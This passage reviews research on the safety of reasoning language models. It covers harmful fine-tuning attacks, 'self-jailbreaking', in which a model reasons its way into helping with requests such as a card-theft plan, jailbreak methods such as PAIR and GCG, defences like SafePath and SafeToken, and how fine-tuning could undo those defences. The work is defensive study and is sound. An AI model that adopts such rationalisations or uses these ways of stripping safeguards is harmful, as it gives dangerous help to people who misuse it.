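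Safety training can also make a model less safe. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety-reasoning examples, raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 26.5% to 71.7%. Measuring $F(k)$ on the fine-tuned model would show whether its unsafe behavior begins in the first few tokens or later in the trace.

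## What fine-tuning has done to the safety of reasoning models

Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples removed nearly all of one reasoning model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also seriously damage safety when it teaches a model to write reasoning traces. Most of the experiments scored only the final answer, so they are better evidence of how much safety a model lost than of where in its trace the loss occurred.

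### A harmful fine-tuning attack on R1-8B

Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025), in *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, fine-tuned R1-8B on 240 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using each example once over 40 updates. They then tested the model on 100 other harmful requests and read every answer themselves, because an automatic classifier had missed many harmful ones. For comparison, they did the same with Mistral-7B, a chat model.

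| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 78% |

The gap between the two models after the attack is weak evidence that reasoning traces make a model easier to attack. Mistral-7B often misunderstood requests that needed specialist knowledge and produced irrelevant text, which Xu and colleagues consider the main reason its rate stopped at 78%. The models also had different developers and training. R1-8B's starting rate of 2% is far below the rates other researchers measured on JailbreakBench, so these test requests may have been easier to refuse, or the human readers may have applied a stricter standard of harm.

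The traces changed along with the answers. Before the attack, R1-8B often recognised the harm in its first few reasoning steps. In other cases it started working on the request and later reversed itself. After the attack, its traces rarely mentioned safety, and when they did, later steps overrode the concern. Some traces gave the model a professional role, such as biomedical researcher, and kept to it. Xu and colleagues read the outputs but didn't count how often each pattern occurred, so their study can't show what share of the damage arose at the start of the trace. They also didn't vary the length of the traces.

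The training examples apparently contained only requests and answers, with no traces. The prediction above was that traces might stay largely safe after training on such data, but R1-8B's became unsafe. This may be because the trace and the answer share weights, or because the training program put the answers where a trace would normally begin. The paper doesn't describe where the program put them. Either way, a developer can't assume that traces will stay safe just because the training data has none.

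### The same mathematics with and without traces

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, made two versions of one harmless dataset to find out what traces contribute. For the first, Qwen3-32B wrote a trace and a step-by-step solution for each of 20,480 mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only outputs with correct answers. For the second, they deleted only the traces.

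They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and InternLM2.5-20B on each version for eight passes, then tested them on 300 HEx-PHI instructions. The judge saw only the final answer. Training with traces raised the ASR substantially in all three models, while training without them raised it much less. The mathematical content can't explain the difference, because both versions contain the same problems and solutions.

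Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to reasoning habits that the model learns from the traces, such as trying another approach when one fails. They hypothesise that a model with these habits treats its refusal policy as another obstacle to get around.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of those habits from the effect of length. A response with a trace could run to 16,384 tokens, so the first version trained the models on far more text. It also made them write more. Qwen3-14B's average response to AlpacaEval's ordinary requests grew from about 500 tokens to 3,300. The extra harm could come from the habits, the larger amount of training text, or the space to reason before answering. Training on traces of different lengths in the same reasoning style would help separate these explanations.

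The three models were also base models, without instruction tuning. They refused many harmful requests, often briefly and immediately, but they had not had full safety training. A chat model's refusals might withstand fine-tuning better or worse.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, which had already gone through safety training. Neither model wrote a marked trace before fine-tuning. After training on the AM-DeepSeek reasoning data, each wrote a trace for some harmful requests and answered others directly. The table gives results on HEx-PHI, where Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it scored 3 or more out of 5. Ren and colleagues used a stricter standard, requiring a score of 5.

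| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before fine-tuning | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Harmful answers after fine-tuning | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| Responses with a trace after fine-tuning | 46% | 60% |
| Harmful answers among responses with a trace | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Harmful answers among responses without one | 1.9% | 4.2% |

More than nine in ten of the harmful answers followed a reasoning trace. Selection probably explains part of this pattern. The models may have refused the most plainly harmful requests at once and written a trace for those they were already more likely to answer. That would explain why the direct responses were harmful less often than the original models' responses. But sorting requests into two groups can't double the overall rate of harmful answers, so fine-tuning must also have made the models comply with requests they used to refuse.

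Harmless reasoning data doesn't always have this effect. Zhu and colleagues tried other models and another dataset, MetaMathQA, which has worked solutions but no marked traces.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AM-DeepSeek | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B, AM-DeepSeek | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AM-DeepSeek, two runs | 7.0% | 6.3% and 4.7% |
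| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10.0% | 12.7% |

Qwen2.5-14B almost never wrote a trace after training, which fits the idea that the damage comes through the trace. Ministral's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 41.5% to 19.0%, so it may have given fewer harmful answers partly because it had become less capable. The MetaMathQA result is consistent with the comparison of mathematics data above, but MetaMathQA differs from AM-DeepSeek in subject and length as well as in lacking marked traces.

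### Traces that justify complying

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) describe how a model can reason its way into complying with a harmful request, although the user has done nothing to trick it. They call this self-jailbreaking. In one example, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model writes in its reasoning trace that this is a problem, then assumes that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helps. In other traces, the model assumes that the request is hypothetical, educational or for a story.

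One study tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Other developers had trained these models on mathematics, code or science, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. Any answer that scored at least 2 out of 5 counted as a success, so these rates include even vague guidance.

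Self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in the traces behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may be responsible for the rest. GPT-5 identified the sentences, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 250 traces.

The models didn't simply copy these justifications from their training data. One of them, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems with reasoning traces. Yong and Bach found none of the justifications' common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in that data.

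The models could still identify harmful requests after fine-tuning. More than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces also described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the StrongREJECT requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, but all of these requests were harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Zhu and colleagues ran a better test because they included harmless requests. Their probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy both before and after fine-tuning.

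Ren and colleagues used fixed rules to search for similar justifications. They flagged a response from Qwen3-14B if its reasoning contained more than two markers, such as an educational framing, a legal warning or a phrase that accepts the user's goal. The rules flagged 6.3% of responses from the base model, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. Across checkpoints of the run with traces, the share closely tracked ASR. But legal warnings also appear in refusals, and some of the difference may reflect length, since a long trace has more chances to contain three markers.

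### Early and late changes in the same model

These justifications can appear well after the tokens that a first-token defence protects. In a trace that Yong and Bach analyse sentence by sentence, s1.1-7B first raises ethical concerns about five sentences in. Sentences that justify complying appear soon afterwards and recur until about sentence 22. The traces that the researchers labelled by hand averaged about 33 sentences. Five protected tokens would cover only part of the first sentence.

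Yong and Bach then tested how self-jailbreaking sentences affect the model. They took 102 examples from s1.1-7B and had the model rewrite each self-jailbreaking sentence until GPT-5 no longer labelled it as one, keeping everything before the sentence the same. They measured how far the original sentence and its replacement each moved the model's activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for the perceived harmfulness of the request.

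| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that the sentences change the model's internal state, but weaker evidence about refusals, because the outcome measured was a pair of activation scores, not a final answer. A sentence that mentions a harmless purpose might lower the harmfulness score merely because of its subject.

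In a steering experiment, the unsteered s1.1-7B went on from such a sentence to outline the harmful task in its final answer about 90% of the time. When the researchers steered its activations towards greater perceived harm, starting just after the sentence, the model refused more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. The outcome could therefore still change well after the trace had begun.

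But fine-tuning had also changed the model before the trace began. At the last token of the prompt, the activations of s1.1-7B leaned strongly towards compliance, while those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaned strongly the other way. The later justifications may partly reflect this earlier shift. These experiments don't show how much of the damage would remain if a developer restored only the early state.

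Zhu and colleagues also used a probe at the end of the prompt to predict whether Qwen2.5-3B or 7B would refuse a harmful request. It did slightly better than a constant guess before fine-tuning, but not after. This would make sense if refusal had come to depend on text the model had not yet written. The probe was trained on only 300 requests, though, so it could easily have missed a signal. Ri and colleagues, using thousands of prompts, predicted refusal fairly well at the first trace token in reasoning models that had not gone through this kind of fine-tuning.

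In their main test, Yong and Bach fixed the trace at 500 tokens for every model, so trace length can't explain the differences among the models. They also didn't vary the length of the traces used in training, so they can't separate the effect of that length from the effects of other features of the data.

### Adding a little safety reasoning

A small amount of safety data prevented most of this damage. Yong and Bach trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again on the 1,000 problems behind s1.1-7B, this time adding 50 examples from STAR-1. In these examples, a trace considers a request in light of a safety policy before the model answers. Yong and Bach repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B. Each cell gives the ASR without the safety examples, then with them.

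| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% / 4.9% | 81.7% / 8.1% |
| StrongREJECT, requests in the past tense | 88.6% / 16.8% | 89.4% / 17.2% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful text prefilled | 92.1% / 14.6% | 93.8% / 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% / 19.7% | 94.1% / 24.6% |

The Qwen model's scores on GPQA and MATH-500 did not fall. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples helped Llama only a little more, with rates of 7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak. A model trained with RECAP, the recovery method described earlier, had lower rates on both tests.

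The safety examples didn't remove self-jailbreaking. About 37% of the retrained Qwen model's safe outputs still had at least one self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace. The model refused in these cases, so a sentence that justifies complying evidently doesn't determine whether the model complies. Yong and Bach also found that the added examples lowered the model's compliance score, which they think is why it could refuse despite its own justifications.

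Fifty STAR-1 examples achieved far more here than 1,000 safety examples did in the early experiments that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. The reasoning in the STAR-1 examples may explain the difference, but the models, training data and scoring also differ. Yong and Bach didn't compare these examples with 50 plain refusals, which would show whether the reasoning is necessary. They also didn't test whether the retrained models refused harmless requests more often.

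The result doesn't carry over to every model. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1 alone made it much less safe. The model already reasoned about safety policies in its own way, and training on another model's traces may have disrupted that reasoning. Yong and Bach also mixed the safety examples only with harmless problems, so their results don't show whether 50 safety examples could offset deliberately harmful ones.

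### Penalising movement along a safety direction

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose adds no safety examples to the training data. It penalises changes in the model's activations along one direction in each of several layers. For the set of layers $M$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}, \qquad d_\ell = \big(h_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{orig}}\big)\cdot \hat{S}_\ell,$$

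where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. To find the safety direction $\hat{S}_\ell$, the researchers gave the original model 520 harmful requests, each once with a standard refusal and once with the beginning of a compliant reply. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states at the last token and scaled it to length one.

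The penalty also applies only at the last token of the input. In a complete training example, that token would come at the end of the final answer, after the whole trace, whereas constrained fine-tuning acts at the start of the output. The penalty limits changes in hidden states, while constrained fine-tuning limits changes in token probabilities. Because the penalty squares the displacement, it can pull a hidden state back towards its original value, but constrained fine-tuning can only slow a change.

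The penalty changed how the model processed harmful requests, even though it was applied only to harmless training examples. In the five penalised layers of the 7B model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the hidden state at the end of harmful prompts by −7.08 on average, away from refusal. With the penalty, the average was +0.05. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which adds the same small set of new weights to the network for every input. Limiting what those weights do to mathematics examples should therefore limit what they do elsewhere. This isn't guaranteed, because the same weights can affect different inputs differently, but the measurement supports it in this case.

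Once the penalty covered the right layers, it brought harmful answers back to about their original level. The two models reached that level in different ways.

| | 3B, ordinary | 3B, penalty | 7B, ordinary | 7B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20.3% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Responses with a trace | 46% | 100% | 60% | 18% |
| Harmful answers among responses with a trace | 42% | 10% | 39% | 42% |
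| SafetyBench accuracy | 57.9% | 69.6% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| GPQA accuracy | 28.6% | 25.9% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The 3B model wrote a reasoning trace for every harmful request, but far fewer of those traces led to harmful answers than before. The 7B model regained its safety mainly by writing far fewer traces and going back to answering without them. When it did write one, it was as likely as before to give a harmful answer, so a developer who needed it to reason about sensitive requests would have gained little.

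On GPQA, both penalised models scored lower than the ordinary fine-tuned ones and slightly lower than the originals. Each score comes from a single run on 448 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The results depend heavily on the choice of layers, and penalising more of them doesn't always help. When Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty in the 7B model from five layers to nine, harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising only two layers brought harmful answers down to 14.3% but cut accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, to 46.0%, compared with 69.1% for the original model.

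The researchers used HEx-PHI both to choose the layers and to measure the final result, so the method may do less well on other harmful requests. The recovery on SafetyBench partly tests this, but choosing the right option in a test is different from refusing a request. The experiments used only harmless training data. The researchers compared responses with and without a trace but didn't measure where in a trace the outcome changed.

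### A first-token constraint when training adds a trace

None of these four studies tested constrained fine-tuning or PACT, and none fine-tuned a model again after recovery training. Zhu and colleagues say matched comparisons with other fine-tuning defences are still needed.

Their results suggest what a first-token constraint might do when harmless data turns a chat model into a reasoning model, though they don't measure it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two Qwen models either replied directly to a harmful request or opened a trace, and nearly all the harmful answers came after a trace. Because the first output token separates these two kinds of response, it may be a much better indicator of safety in a model at this stage than "Okay" is in a model that always reasons.

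Constraining the first few tokens would probably preserve many direct refusals, but it would do so by making reasoning traces hard to learn. The original chat models never opened with a thinking marker, so the constraint would make that marker as hard to learn as any other very unlikely opening. This would happen on every prompt, including the mathematics problems that the developer wants the model to reason about.

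The developer could leave the marker unconstrained and protect the five tokens after it. But the constraint would then compare the new model with a chat model that had not been trained to write traces. Safety training had shaped the chat model's replies, so its predictions for the start of a trace might have little to do with refusal.

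## Fixing the opening of the trace as a defence

A first-token constraint preserves a model's usual opening, but for a reasoning model this is a word or phrase such as "Okay", which has little to do with refusal. Several groups have instead replaced the usual opening with one that makes refusal more likely. If the model nearly always opens its trace with a phrase $s$, its overall refusal rate on a prompt $x$ is roughly $P_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x, s)$. This approach needs little or no training if the model already tends to refuse after $s$.

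### SafePath

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained models to open the trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The phrase is eight tokens long, and the loss on a harmful prompt covers only those tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{8} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}).$$

Each training example stops after the phrase without closing the trace, so the model isn't trained on how to continue. For R1-8B, the researchers used 40 harmful prompts, 40 solved mathematics problems and 20 updates, which took a minute and a half. For R1-7B, they used 400 harmful prompts, no mathematics problems and 100 updates.

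They also tried the phrase without any training. The program that runs the model inserts it at the start of every trace, whether or not the request is harmful. Each cell below gives the results for the original model, the model with the inserted phrase, and the trained model, in that order.

| Test | R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful answers | 49.2% / 14.8% / 10.4% | 37.3% / 9.8% / 0.0% |
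| BeaverTails, harmful answers | 41.4% / 22.1% / 12.7% | 36.2% / 20.7% / 7.7% |
| MATH500, correct answers | 94.8% / 94.6% / 94.4% | 90.4% / 80.6% / 84.0% |
| GPQA, correct answers | 54.6% / 49.5% / 51.0% | 44.4% / 52.5% / 48.0% |

On StrongREJECT, the inserted phrase alone produced most of the improvement, so these models already tended fairly strongly to refuse after it. The tendency was weaker in the smallest distilled model (1.5 billion parameters), where harmful answers fell only from 51.9% to 34.6%. The StrongREJECT test used only 60 requests, so a model with a true rate of up to about 5% could still score 0%.

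The wording of the phrase affects both safety and accuracy. Jeung and colleagues also trained R1-8B to open with "I think it's a harmful request". Harmful answers on BeaverTails fell to 2.7%, but accuracy on MATH500 fell to 47.6%, because the model began writing the phrase on mathematics problems too and then left them unsolved. A phrase closer to a refusal produces refusals more reliably, but it makes the model less helpful when it appears on a harmless request. SafePath's phrase is less closely tied to refusal, so the model can still reason towards a helpful answer.

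The phrase also works much better at the start of the trace than at the end. When the researchers put a similar reminder at the end, the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT was 30.4 percentage points higher for R1-7B and 18.1 points higher for R1-8B than with the phrase at the start. The resulting rates, about 45% and 28%, were not far below the original ones. By the end, the trace may already contain much of a harmful answer.

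The trained model sometimes repeats the phrase later in the trace, although it learned to write the phrase only at the start. R1-8B wrote it an average of 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request and more than eight times under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR still succeeded 26.3% of the time, down from 95.0%, so repeating the phrase often doesn't guarantee a refusal.

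### One forced word and one learned embedding

Yang and colleagues had measured the drop in the refusal signal at the first generated token. When they forced that token to be "Safety", the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-7B.

Longer openings weren't consistently better. SafePath's full phrase gave rates of 10.5% in R1-8B and 24.6% in R1-7B. A three-token phrase worked best in R1-8B (3.5%), and a five-token phrase worked best in R1-7B (15.7%). Adding the refusal direction to the activations at the first token, without changing the word, brought the rates down to about 7% in R1-8B and 15% in R1-7B.

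Forcing the trace to start with "Safety" both adds a safety word and removes "Okay". Testing a neutral word in the same position would have separated the two effects, but all of the forced openings mentioned safety.

Because the best wording varied between models, Yang and colleagues replaced the words with a learned vector. Their method, SafeToken, adds one new token to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. For R1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The embedding starts as a copy of the one for "Safety", and the researchers then train it on 1,000 examples to make safe traces and answers more likely to follow. When the model is in use, the program inserts the token between every prompt and the trace.

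The table compares SafeToken with SafePath and STAR-1, which fine-tunes the whole model on the safety-reasoning examples described earlier. Each cell gives the ASR on StrongREJECT, the ASR on WildJailbreak and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Defence | R1-8B | R1-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% / 50.8% / 5.2% | 49.2% / 52.7% / 13.2% | 5.8% / 39.8% / 1.6% |
| SafePath phrase, inserted | 10.5% / 29.8% / 22.4% | 24.6% / 35.8% / 38.0% | 0.3% / 18.4% / 6.0% |
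| SafePath, trained | 2.6% / 0.8% / 74.8% | 6.4% / 17.6% / 54.8% | 1.9% / 14.7% / 9.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0.3% / 7.8% / 25.2% | 0.2% / 15.1% / 41.6% | 0.0% / 5.5% / 44.8% |
| SafeToken | 2.2% / 23.2% / 11.6% | 4.8% / 24.9% / 37.2% | 0.0% / 16.4% / 11.2% |

SafeToken nearly matched STAR-1 on direct requests but did worse on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. GCG attacks on R1-8B succeeded 25.3% of the time with SafeToken, compared with 3.8% with STAR-1. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks stop the model from recognising the harm. A token that helps the model act on harm it has recognised would then help little.

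SafeToken's position was crucial. When the researchers trained the same kind of token to go before the prompt instead of after it, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 41.9% in R1-8B and 64.9% in R1-7B, both higher than with no defence.

### Reminders only when the trace looks unsafe

*SAFEPATH*'s inserted phrase appears in every trace, including those for harmless requests. SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, uses a separate safety model to score the trace so far after each reasoning step. It intervenes only when the score is below a threshold. It then discards the latest step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model try again.

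The researchers chose the reminder by having GPT-4 suggest short phrases, then comparing how often each led to a safe next step and how much it changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. Phrases that don't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", did not bring the trace above the threshold. This suggests that interrupting the model isn't enough, although this experiment used different models from the forced-word experiment.

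The tests covered six models that reason about images as well as text. On the JailbreakV-28K benchmark, the attack success rate for LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. On Hades, which hides harmful intent in images, the rate for R1-Onevision fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. The average rate over five models was 44.0% with no defence, 31.8% with SafePath's inserted phrase and 5.3% with SafeThink. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, stayed at 63.5%, though such problems are a weak test of over-refusal. SafeThink's phrases came from examples in the same four benchmarks used for testing, so it may do less well on unfamiliar attacks.

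The reminder seems to matter more than the repeated attempts. The researchers sampled up to 20 next steps without it and kept the safest, but the trace still stayed below the safety threshold. With the reminder, two samples were enough. The models could evidently continue safely, but almost never did so without the reminder.

The researchers allowed reminders only in the first $m$ steps to test how early they had to come. In three combinations of model and benchmark, the ASR fell to a low level by $m = 3$, and often by $m = 2$. These steps are units of reasoning rather than tokens, so they probably extend well beyond the five tokens that constrained fine-tuning protects. The experiment shows that early reminders are enough, but it doesn't show that later ones would fail, because no run withheld the reminders until later.

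### Refusing before the trace begins

Chen and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests directly and write a trace only for harmless ones. Their method, PreSafe, uses a small classifier that has learned to predict whether a safer model would refuse a request. During training, an extra linear layer tries to reproduce the classifier's prediction from the reasoning model's hidden states for the prompt. The loss is

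$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{align}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ trains the refusals and ordinary answers, and $L_{\text{align}}$ is the error of the linear layer's prediction. This error also adjusts the model's own weights, so its hidden states come to carry a clearer refusal signal before the first output token.

PreSafe lowered R1-7B's ASR from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak. Without the second loss term, which trains the hidden states, the rates were 11.2% and 53.6%. Training the model to write refusals was therefore nearly enough for direct requests, but most of the protection against jailbreaks came from training the hidden states.

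Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, had less success with direct refusals. They trained four models on 1,000 examples in which an empty trace came before a fixed refusal. Averaged over direct requests and two kinds of attack, R1-7B's ASR stayed at 63.3% after this training, while R1-8B's fell from 60.0% to 34.7%. The refusals may not have carried over to outputs in which the model wrote a trace.

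Qwen3-14B did learn from the same examples. Its rate fell from 60.0% to 1.3%, but its score on a programming benchmark also fell, from 63.9% to 25.9%. Direct refusals may have worked better for Chen and colleagues because they used about 5,000 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Ri and colleagues tested the inserted SafePath phrase on their difficult harmful and harmless prompts. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the phrase lowered the ASR from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. The table gives the ASR, then the over-refusal rate, for the other three models. SafeKey also trains on safety traces, but adds objectives that encourage the model to write a key sentence that identifies the risk.

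| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| SafePath phrase, inserted | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |

The inserted phrase raised over-refusal in every model, by 3.9 to 33.4 percentage points. The effects of the trained methods varied more, ranging from a 30.1-point fall to a 39.5-point rise for STAR-1 and from a 25.5-point fall to a 22.0-point rise for SafeKey. The falls on GPT-OSS-20B came with a large rise in harmful answers. Ri and colleagues conclude that existing defences mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

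That conclusion fits some models better than others. With the inserted phrase, Phi-4-Reasoning refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones (71.9% versus 68.1%). In Olmo, the gap between the two refusal rates widened from about 8 points to 20, and in Qwen3-8B from 7 to 18. This is some evidence that the phrase helped these two models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, although refusing more often can also widen the gap.

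Over-refusal would be lower on everyday requests. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with PreSafe refused 7.0% to 13.8% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, compared with 4.0% to 16.8% for the original models. Over-refusal also depends on the training data. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found rates of only 2.7% to 14.7% on XSTest after training with their better sets of safety traces, which lowered the average ASR to between 1.3% and 12.7%. Including 100 other XSTest requests in the training data probably helped.

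In that study, short traces and traces that followed a fixed template worked about as well as long ones, which somewhat supports the idea that safety doesn't require much reasoning. But all three kinds of trace analysed the request before refusing, so they contained more than a fixed opening.

### What fine-tuning could undo

None of these experiments fine-tuned a protected model on harmful examples afterwards. What would happen has to be inferred from how each defence works.

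If the provider's program inserts the phrase when the model is used, fine-tuning can't remove it. But the refusal rate after fine-tuning is $P_{\theta'}(\text{refuse} \mid x, s)$, so the protection depends on whether the new weights $\theta'$ still lead to refusal after the phrase, and they may not. In the harmful fine-tuning attack on R1-8B described earlier, the model usually overrode the safety concern in the few traces that still mentioned one. Even without such an attack, a model can continue the phrase harmfully. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* shows a trace that opens with SafePath's phrase and then starts working out how to make a malicious file look harmless.

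The evidence is more encouraging for models that lost safety through reasoning training rather than training on harmful examples. R1-Onevision's attack success rate on Hades was 69.1%, compared with 19.1% for the model it came from. SafeThink lowered it to 5.7%, so the reasoning training had not removed the model's ability to continue safely after a reminder. Training on harmful answers might remove that ability more directly.

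The provider also has to decide whether to insert the phrase during training. If it does, every harmful example trains the model to comply after the phrase. Leaving the phrase out looks safer, because fine-tuning can then affect what follows it only through the shared weights, which might preserve more refusals. However, a customer could still include the phrase in the training data.

SafeToken may have an advantage here because the provider can retrain its embedding after the customer fine-tunes the model. Yang and colleagues report that training takes minutes on a single GPU. The new embedding could adapt to the changed weights, but only if some input vector can still restore refusals. SafeThink's safety model is separate, so fine-tuning the reasoning model can't change it. If reminders stopped working, the program could end the output instead. As with the probe described earlier, whoever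 controls the program can switch these protections off.

A phrase learned in the weights is easier to lose. R1-8B learned SafePath's phrase in only 20 updates, and ordinary fine-tuning on traces that open with "Okay" would train against it. Jeung and colleagues tested replacing the phrase with a sentence about giving the user clear instructions. Harmful answers on BeaverTails rose only from 7.7% to 8.6% in the trained R1-8B, and from 12.7% to 18.6% in the trained R1-7B. This suggests that the protection doesn't depend entirely on the opening. However, the same sentence made the original models less harmful, so it was a weak attack, and the test didn't change the weights, as fine-tuning would.

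Constrained fine-tuning could help keep a learned phrase in place, because the first token would then help predict the outcome. Suppose a SafePath model opens its traces on harmful requests with "Okay" 0.5% of the time, and harmful fine-tuning raises this to 50%. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Qi and colleagues used for the first token, the gradient weight would fall to $2/(1+100^{0.5})$, or about 0.18. The minimum calculated earlier for a model that normally opens with "Okay" was 0.85. With $\beta = 2$, the weight in the SafePath model would be about 0.0002. A developer combining the two methods should therefore tighten the constraint on the first token and extend it to all eight tokens of the phrase.

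PreSafe offers a similar opportunity, since its models begin their refusals at the first output token. But in either case, the constraint would preserve only the opening. A model rarely complies after a direct refusal, but after "Let's think about safety first" the rest of the trace can still lead to either refusal or compliance, and fine-tuning could change which one follows.
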